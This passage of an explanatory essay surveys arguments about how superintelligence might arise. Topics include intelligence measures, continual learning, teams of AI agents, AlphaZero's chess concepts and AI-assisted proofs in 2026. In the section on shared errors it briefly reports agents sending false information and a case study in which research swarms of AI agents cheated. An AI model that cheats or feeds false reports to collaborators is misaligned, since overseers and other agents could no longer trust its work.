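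Suppose two systems reach the same level at a new game for which $G$ is 0.6 and $P$ is 0.1. The first needed an $E$ of 0.2 and the second an $E$ of 0.5. Their scores are 2 and 1, so the first counts as twice as intelligent although it plays no better. If a third system has already practised every situation that can arise in the test, its $G$ is zero, and so is its score, however well it plays. Chollet reasons that developers can produce any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge, so we cannot tell from skill alone how a system would handle something new.

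A system that had practised everything would be a superintelligence by the definition in people and years, since that definition counts only results. But nobody can practise everything, and research problems are by definition unsolved. Chollet's measure therefore matters most for new problems that can't be built from familiar pieces. He expects to handle these with a system that writes a new program for each unfamiliar task, using a neural network to guide the search for that program. Other researchers still use his puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) generates thousands of new ones, and reports that even the best model it tested struggled to solve every test input within a task.

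### Why people generalise better

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what they can do, and expected progress to depend again on new research, though with much bigger computers than before.

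Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, but with far more practice. This would explain how a model can score highly on hard tests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

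One objection is that evolution has already given people much of what they need. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and our ancestors did neither, so he inferred that people have a better way of learning. He hinted that he had an idea of what it was but declined to discuss it.

His inference is plausible, but it is hard to compare the data that people and models have learned from. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* gives LeCun's estimate that the internet's public text is about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. If so, a student who starts programming has already received a great deal of data, though much of it is repetitive. People may generalise better partly because they have seen and handled things, which would support LeCun's proposal rather than the need for a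 new learning rule.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspects that a system trained mostly on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, call this the *abstraction barrier*. In a thought experiment similar to Silver and Sutton's, they imagine a modern model that knows only the science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

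The argument for this comes from *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), which is mainly about whether a computer could be conscious. The voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, and they count as zeros and ones only because someone has decided which voltages to treat as which. Lerchner argues that this step always requires an agent that already has experiences, so manipulating symbols cannot produce the experience that symbols depend on. If the same holds for concepts, a computer could recombine the concepts it was given but could not extract new ones from the physical world.

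This last step seems the weakest. LeWorldModel's encoder learned to turn raw pixels into numbers that track a block's position, though nobody gave it that concept. A defender could reply that people chose the camera and the task, and that position is a concept people already had. But the argument for a barrier would then need a clearer test of what counts as new.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many cases, and *abduction* invents an explanation for a surprising fact. He believes language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

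His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted every known measurement except a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction error would have had almost nothing to correct, and might have accepted Vulcan as the explanation. Einstein started instead from the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915. But he thinks inventing those assumptions requires physical simulation, so he, like LeCun, proposes a world model as the remedy.

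Zahavy is probably right that prediction error alone would have been a poor guide. But a reasoner can also look for contradictions between theories, and Zahavy concedes that an AI could have noticed the one between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light. A single discovery by an exceptional physicist is also weak evidence about what language models can never do.

### Learning after training ends

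Developers normally fix a model's parameters before they release it. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) say that a model learns "essentially nothing" after that. Their claim overlooks what a model learns from its prompt, although this is lost when the conversation ends unless the system saves notes. *Continual learning* is the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing old skills. A superintelligence would probably need it, because in the last year of a ten-year project it would have to use what it had learned in the first.

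Simply continuing to train the model does not solve the problem, because the same parameters serve many skills. A model with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ shows why. The first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Starting from zero, training raises both parameters equally, to $w_1=1$, $w_2=1$. The second task is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only $w_1$ affects this output, so training raises it to 3. The model now outputs 4 on the first task instead of 2. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It happened even though $w_1=3$, $w_2=-1$ would have solved both tasks.

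Training on both tasks together would find that solution, but the developer would have to keep the old examples and train on them again. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method that avoids this by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. It allowed a single network to learn ten Atari games in turn, although not as well as ten separate networks. In the small example, a moderate penalty on each parameter would leave $w_1$ at 2 and $w_2$ at 1, which gets both tasks wrong. A large network has more room to avoid such conflicts, but it also has many more skills to preserve.

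Dupoux and colleagues believe that current models have a more basic problem than forgetting. Engineers decide which data a model sees, in what order, and what it should optimise, whereas a toddler with a new toy switches between watching, copying and experimenting without such help. They propose a design with one part that learns by observation, another that learns by action, and a controller that selects which to use and on what data. A process modelled on evolution would tune the controller and the starting state of the other two parts over many simulated lifetimes. They present this as a roadmap rather than a working system, and simulating so many lifetimes could take a lot of computing power.

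Yuan and Chua also want a system to keep learning while it is in use. Their system would compress its experience into a lasting memory, use that memory to predict the effects of each possible action, and correct itself whenever a prediction failed. They hold that a system without memory, prediction or active learning would be fundamentally incomplete.

### Whether additions to today's methods would be enough

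Genewein and colleagues agree that current pretraining, fine-tuning and test-time compute are probably not enough even for human-level AI, but they think developers may be able to add what is missing without replacing the rest. Developers have already added reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and retrieval of stored documents. Many researchers are now working on larger memories, continual learning and practice in interactive environments. A system could also save its discoveries as notes and programs for developers to train the next model on, which would be a slow kind of continual learning. Most known weaknesses have shrunk somewhat with each generation of models, though Genewein and colleagues don't rule out that some, possibly including the abstraction barrier, will need a major change.

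History supports this reply, since critics have often mistaken a weakness of the models of their time for a limit of the method. But the reply may be hard to disprove, because its defenders can describe almost any invention as one more addition to the existing method.

Each of the critics' claims can be tested. LeCun would be wrong if a robot controlled by a language model learned to do housework in unfamiliar homes with no more practice than a teenager needs. Chollet's and Sutskever's doubts would be much weaker if larger models, trained as they are today, learned really unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as people do. Lerchner and Zahavy would both be wrong if a model that knew only the science of 1905 proposed the main ideas of general relativity without hints from anyone who knew the answer. A model's failure to do this would prove much less, because there may be too little text from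 before 1905 to train a modern model. Present methods would prove sufficient for continual learning if a model steadily improved at a job for a year without losing old skills or needing engineers to choose its data.

People who expect additions to today's methods to be enough would be wrong if the same gaps were just as wide after a hundredfold increase in computing power and several more additions. The evidence against them would be stronger if a system built on a different principle then closed one of those gaps without using more data or computation.

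Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as another principle. LeWorldModel's predictor is a Transformer, the same kind of network that language models use. If a developer attached such a predictor to a language model and the combination worked, LeCun could say the missing principle had been necessary, and his opponents could say the predictor was only another component.

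## The view that it would be a collective of many systems

Some researchers expect a superintelligence to be a large system of many parts, none of which is superintelligent on its own. A language model joined to a separate world model would be a much smaller system of this kind. An aircraft company can build an airliner that none of its engineers could build alone, and on this view an organisation of AI systems could outperform people in the same way.

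### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the most developed version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected that studies of superintelligence usually assume a single mind with goals, modelled on an idealised human decision-maker. He started instead from the systems that AI developers produce to perform tasks for people, which he calls *services*. Each service has a bounded task, such as translation or circuit design. As developers automate more tasks, the services together come to cover nearly everything that people want done.

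The services can also cover tasks that nobody foresaw, because developing AI is itself a set of tasks that services can perform. Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads a new kind of scan. One service could collect examples, another could train a network on them, and a third could test the result against doctors' diagnoses. Together they would produce the scan reader, although none of them can read a scan. For Drexler, general intelligence is this ability to develop new capabilities. Customers could still order a general agent, but it would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on it.

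AI practice has since moved partly away from Drexler's account. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation in today's groups of AI systems is often superficial, because the members are usually one general model with different instructions. The groups gain mostly from working in parallel. Drexler could reply that his account describes what systems do and leaves open how engineers build them, so a general model with a bounded task still counts as a service. That reply makes his view easier to defend but less informative about how a superintelligence would work.

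### Millions of copies

Genewein and colleagues describe a developer running millions of copies of a human-level model. If effective compute grows at the rate given earlier, each copy running today could multiply within a decade into more copies than there are people alive. No copy would be more intelligent than the original, but together they could form a very large organisation.

A single model could manage the whole collective. If a thousand employees each write ten pages a week, a human director cannot read all 10,000 pages. Companies therefore add layers of managers who summarise, and each summary leaves out some information. A model could read every page and answer every employee.

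The copies could also coordinate through markets. Suppose a thousand agents want time on the same laboratory robot. In an auction, each agent bids what it expects its experiment to be worth, and the highest bidders get the robot. The others can judge from the price whether to wait, and no agent has to understand all thousand experiments. This works only if agents lose something when they overestimate their own ideas, such as part of a fixed budget. Genewein and colleagues expect different forms of organisation to suit different situations.

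They also draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that an organised group can be an agent with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. A well-known voting puzzle shows how this can happen. Three advisers, A, B and C, must decide whether to approve a drug, and the rule is to approve it only if it is both safe and effective. A thinks it is both, B thinks it is safe but ineffective, and C thinks it is effective but unsafe. Two of the three therefore believe it is safe, and two believe it is effective. If the committee votes on each question and then applies the rule, it will approve the drug, although B and C would both reject it. In the same way, a fully automated company could hold many positions that most of its members do not share.

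### How a group can outperform its members

The most obvious method is to split the problem. An agent that cannot process a 500,000-line program all at once might handle 5,000 lines, and a hundred such agents could cover the whole program if someone first decides how the parts connect. Agents can also try rival approaches to the same part and keep the best. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that searches for new uses of existing drugs by holding tournaments between hypotheses.

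Specialising is easier for machines than for people. A hospital has to train every surgeon separately over many years, but a developer could train one copy of a model in a narrow field, run as many copies as the work requires, and stop them when demand falls. Copies can also pool what they learn, which Drexler illustrates with self-driving cars.

Cross-checking matters most on large jobs. Suppose a design has 10,000 parts and the agents get each part right 99.9% of the time. Only about one design in 22,000 will be free of mistakes. If other agents find and correct 99.9% of the mistakes, about 99% of designs will be free of them. This assumes that the checkers don't tend to miss the same mistakes that the designers make.

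### The limits of parallel work

Adding agents does nothing for steps that have to wait for one another. Suppose a job would take one agent 100 days. Five of those days consist of steps that each need the previous result, and the other 95 days' work divides perfectly. If $s$ is the sequential share, here 5%, then $n$ agents finish the job faster by a factor of:

$$S(n)=\frac{1}{s+\dfrac{1-s}{n}}$$

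Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*. As $n$ grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the factor approaches but never exceeds $1/s$, or 20. The last column of the table gives the total work if every agent also needs a day to study the background before it starts.

| Agents | Days to finish | Times faster | Total agent-days, with a day's briefing each |
|---|---|---|---|
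| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 110 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 5.10 | 19.6 | 1,100 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves less than a day but uses 900 more agent-days. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this kind of trade-off in a September 2026 essay, *Swarm scaling*. Genewein and colleagues cite it among studies of how adding agents trades speed against total tokens. Ord also notes, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, that the well-known graphs of how long a task a single AI agent can complete leave out what the work costs.

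Copying can reduce the briefing, because a new copy can start with everything the original has read. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, expects that replacing human researchers with machines could therefore bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together usefully, though he thinks the number would still be finite. A second team that rediscovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing, unlike a second car factory, which doubles output. Research also has steps that must happen in sequence. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

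Researchers also couldn't avoid the waiting by trying everything at once, because there are far too many possibilities, as with the courier's routes. Better tools can raise the limit, though. Trammell's example is an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let many engineers test ideas at the same time.

Sequential steps also make it harder for a collective to meet the definition of superintelligence that is stated in people and years. Ten thousand experts who work on a problem for ten years have already divided it among themselves. Suppose that four of those years went to steps that had to follow one another. Agents working at human speed would need at least four years by the same route, however many of them there were, and to meet the definition they would have to finish in about one. They would have to work at least four times as fast as people, or find a route with fewer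 sequential steps.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers. A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out the work and checks it. A decentralised team debates as equals, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion. They tested 260 combinations of model, tasks and arrangement, using nine language models and six sets of tasks. The teams in the main comparison had up to four agents. Each team had the same tools as a single agent, and its members shared the same total allowance, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

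The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Office work | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |

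Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents at web research (34.7%) and office work (66.4%). Across all tasks and arrangements, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average, but the results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss.

Kim and colleagues examined the agents' records to see why. To assess a merger, one agent in a centralised team researched the regulators and the news, another the companies' official filings, and a third the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to research all of this in turn and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. The team of agents needed only the one that did the crafting, but it assigned another to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and a third to check the inventory,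 which every agent could already see.

Coordination also used up the allowance of 4,800 tokens. A single agent took about seven turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44, which left about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid team. In a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. They also tested teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly weak model, did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in decentralised teams and gained little from having more than five in centralised ones.

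Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. The evidence for that figure is weak. Decentralised teams outperformed single agents on office work, where single agents already scored 63%, and on financial analysis OpenAI's models reportedly scored 46.5% alone and 79% in centralised teams. The effect behind the threshold is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. How well a task can be divided seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help.

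These experiments show that teams often waste a fixed budget. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligent collective, because its developer could give each new copy its own budget. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and 4,800 tokens is shorter than many magazine articles. The independent teams also had no way to choose between their members' answers, so their poor results are not evidence against using a reliable verifier to pick the best of many attempts.

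Later work has remained sceptical. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that earlier scaling studies did not include users. It concludes that, for agents that serve users, the burden of proof lies with anyone who proposes a team.

### Shared errors and false beliefs

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens both voting and cross-checking. Suppose each of 101 agents answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose a shared misconception makes all of them wrong on 30% of the questions, and each is right about 86% of the time on the rest. Each agent is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority can be right at most 70% of the time, however many agents vote.

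Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. But he argues that developers can reshape neural networks much more freely than anyone can reshape a brain, so they should eventually be able to build teams more varied than human ones. The early evidence is not encouraging. When Kim and colleagues mixed different models for web research, centralised teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams of only the stronger model, and decentralised teams did 2 points better. But these teams combined strong models with weaker ones, so the study did not test equally able agents that think differently. Pooling experience also reduces variety, because copies that learn everything from one another become more alike.

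False beliefs can spread even among varied agents. If one agent enters a wrong measurement in a shared file, a hundred others may build on it, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Genewein and colleagues list the spread of false beliefs among the unsolved problems, along with agents that send false information. They also cite a 2026 case study of research swarms in which both cheating and whistleblowing emerged.

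The usual remedy is to have agents check claims before others rely on them. Kim and colleagues found that teams with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams of independent agents made 4.6% more. They also estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, measured by the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. Checking also takes effort away from the task, and the centralised teams did not complete more tasks overall than single agents.

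### One integrated system or many

A single agent can refer to every earlier step of its work, whereas members of a team have to compress what they know into messages. A designer may tell a colleague that a part failed without mentioning the faint noise beforehand that would have explained why. Kim and colleagues cite work by Gao and others in which the benefit of teams shrank as the underlying models improved. Sutton's bitter lesson suggests a further objection, that a division of labour designed by people builds in human know-how that a larger general model may later make unnecessary.

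Even a very capable system has limited attention and cannot run two long experiments at the same time without dividing that attention or copying itself. Agents might also learn to divide the work themselves, though Kim and colleagues consider it an open question whether large groups would develop useful specialisation on their own. They suggest that models could lose less in communication by exchanging their internal activity directly instead of writing text. If identical copies did this continuously, it would become hard to distinguish a collective from a single mind. Genewein and colleagues already allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

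### Problems that no member understands

Groups of people already do things that no member fully understands. No one knows every step in making a modern computer chip, but specialists understand their own steps and rely on each other for the rest. Agents could produce a very long proof in the same way. If they divided a theorem into 10,000 smaller claims, and a proof checker such as Lean verified each claim and that together they imply the theorem, the group could be sure of the theorem even if no member could follow the whole proof.

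In principle, the members of a collective need to understand very little. People who can only do arithmetic could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and, given enough time, beat opponents far better than any of them. But someone had to write the chess program, and someone would also have to find a way to divide the work of proving a theorem.

Genewein and colleagues think that a group could go far beyond human level even if the abstraction barrier stopped every member from forming new concepts. That seems plausible when the solution combines many familiar ideas, since a large group can try and check more combinations. But a collective of human-level members might fail when the solution needs an idea that none of them can form. Extra copies with the same limitation would help only if they came across the idea by trial and error and could test whether it worked, and even then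 they might not be able to explain the answer.

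## Can a machine learn what no human could teach it?

Sceptics think any system that starts from human text can only rearrange human ideas. In their view, pretraining supplies those ideas, reinforcement learning makes the model pick the right ones more often, and neither adds new ones. If they are right, running more copies of a model will not solve a problem that needs a new idea. Silver and Sutton share the doubt about human text, but they expect a system that acts and searches to get beyond human ideas.

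Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new idea. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three levels of creativity. *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a mathematician applies geometry to a question about whole numbers. *Exploring* finds something new within accepted rules, such as an unknown theorem that follows from Euclid's axioms. *Transforming* changes the rules, as when nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and obtained geometries that his system had ruled out.

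A system that combined human ideas well enough might make discoveries that no person would have reached, even if it never transformed anything. Every computer program is a combination of a small set of basic instructions. Someone who knows 10,000 techniques could apply five of them in sequence in 10²⁰ ways, though almost none of those sequences would prove anything.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

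AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, not from human players. It still learned much that people already knew. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

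Schut and colleagues began with AlphaZero's search, which produces one preferred line of play and several inferior ones in each position. The network represents every position along these lines as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that was higher for the preferred line than for the inferior ones at every step, while using as few of the numbers as possible. Each such sum was a candidate concept. One might track how much space White's pieces control, for example. They used only positions where a weaker and a stronger version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because those were likely to involve something it learned late in training.

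Fewer than 2% of the candidates then passed two tests, one of whether a system could teach the concept to another system and one of novelty. For the first, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose its teacher's move in fewer than a fifth of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the second, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reproduce it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than from its activity on the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

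Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
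|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards. On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before and two of four afterwards. In one puzzle on that concept, White advances a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. In another, White uses a bishop to provoke Black into a small pawn move, which leaves a weakness that makes it worth giving up White's queen several moves later. The teaching did not always work. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over a lost pawn, but missed its move in a new puzzle on the same idea.

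The improvement is encouraging, but no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, and the second set may have been easier for some players. The novelty test compared only samples of games, in the form AlphaZero's network represents them, so some human players may already have known the ideas. But grandmasters called some of the moves new or unnatural, which is good evidence that a machine can find worthwhile ideas its makers did not supply.

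In Boden's terms this was exploring, because the rules of chess stayed fixed. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar ones in unfamiliar ways, and they conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp. However, they had already discarded every concept that another network could not learn quickly. AlphaZero may well have other concepts that no grandmaster could learn, and this method would not have found them.

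### A pupil that outplays its teachers

A system trained only to imitate human games can also surpass the people who played them. *Transcendence* (2024) reports that several chess models did so by averaging out the players' mistakes.

Suppose that in a certain position 40% of players find the best move, and the others split evenly between three bad moves. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40% and each bad move 20%. If it picks moves in those proportions, it plays only as well as they do. But its developer can lower the *temperature*, written $T$, which makes likely moves even likelier:

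$$p_T(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the model originally gave to move $a$, and the sum is over all possible moves $b$. At $T=1$ the probabilities stay the same. The best move's probability rises to 57% at $T=0.5$ and 84% at $T=0.25$, and it approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. A model trained on the games of players who blunder in different positions can therefore blunder less than any of them, for the same reason that a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters.

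The method fails when most players share a mistake. If 60% of them choose the same bad move, a low temperature makes the model choose it every time. The model also won't find a move that no player in the data would consider. *Transcendence* claims only that low temperatures remove errors, and presents no evidence that they lead to new abstract reasoning. A language model could become better than every individual expert in this way, but it would need another method to correct an error that all the experts make.

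### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning with a verifier could supply that correction, because the verifier rewards a right answer even if every expert would have got it wrong. But the model has to produce the answer before the verifier can reward it. Critics therefore suspect that this training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do.

Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, or $1-(1-p)^k$ as given earlier. A model's score on a set of problems is its average pass@k across them. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

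| Attempts per problem | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good when each model gets one attempt per problem. But if each gets a hundred attempts, the untrained model usually solves problem B, while the trained model can no longer solve it.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on models of several families and sizes, using several training algorithms. They concluded that all the reasoning paths in the trained models were already present in the original models, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems the originals could, as happened with B.

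*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often has this effect, but describes a method that avoids it. The researchers first used repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then guided the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning made the new patterns of reasoning dependable. Models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families scored higher with both one attempt and 256 attempts. This shows that the original model's limits need not be permanent. It is weaker evidence about learning without a teacher, because the new patterns came from the guidance.

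Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. If a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone who guesses at random 256 times has a 23% chance of hitting it. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would deal with lucky guesses, but a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof. If that counted as an ability, AlphaZero's training would have added nothing either, because its network started with random parameters and could already have played a perfect game by accident. A system doesn't usefully have an ability that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

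A model that becomes more reliable at each step can also start to solve longer problems, and then train on them. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step of a twenty-step proof from 10% to 90%, its chance of completing the proof rises from about 1 in 10²⁰ to 12%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but now it completes the whole proof often enough to learn from it. So Yue and colleagues' result is probably a fair description of the training they studied, but it does not set a limit on what many rounds of such training could achieve.

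### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has provided the best test cases, because a new theorem cannot be in the training data and a computer can often check the proof. Exams such as FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, are less informative. The news site QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so these scores show only that AI has caught up with specialists.

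The open Erdős problems are a better test, because nobody knows the answers. Problem 728 has a Lean proof, but the low success rate in DeepMind's project is a reason to distrust other claims until somebody checks them.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved it could, if a suitable outside force acted on the fluid. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, OpenAI wrote its results in full in Lean. In late November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not yet fully vetted it.

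Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted progress he made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, on related equations. They were following a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so people were already close to this result. On 20 November they released a 79-page paper claiming that the speed can become infinite without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that outsiders could not confirm the proof because it depends on a numerical certificate that had not yet been released.

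In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that mistakes have since led to some retractions but does not identify the papers. Nobody could assess the whole batch quickly, and the number of manuscripts is weak evidence of how many contain a new idea.

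Two of OpenAI's manuscripts concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero is a negative even number or has a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscripts made weaker claims, one that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and the other that none has a real part above 11/12. kwnorton reports in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that the mathematician Alexander Dunn believed the 11/12 proof was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it in late October. That proof drew on techniques Dunn had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł.

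### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge also announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

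The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Members of the two communities ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. They checked an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

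People had to settle what the statement of Erdős problem 728 meant, but the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was written before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added this statement to Mathlib. Two further tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the generalised one, which Alpöge says his method also proves. It also shows that OpenAI's two claims about the zeta function are true, because the nontrivial zeros all have real part 1/2, which is below both limits. The arguments in OpenAI's manuscripts could still be wrong.

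It is harder to establish how much of the proof came from Claude, because the only account is Alpöge's, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He says the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting using functions that vanish several times at the same point, which mathematicians can detect by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so Alpöge instead used a chain of transformations called theta lifts, which he reached by combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem. Claude then suggested using $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he lists it as one of tens of such moments.

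Alpöge also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". If his account is accurate, Claude supplied steps that he could not have taught it. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University nevertheless thought Alpöge was central to choosing which ideas to pursue, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse.

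Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he doubted any human was about to find this proof, though he expected simpler proofs to follow. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and free of major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission. If Masullo can finish it, people could have settled the hypothesis without AI, by a different route.

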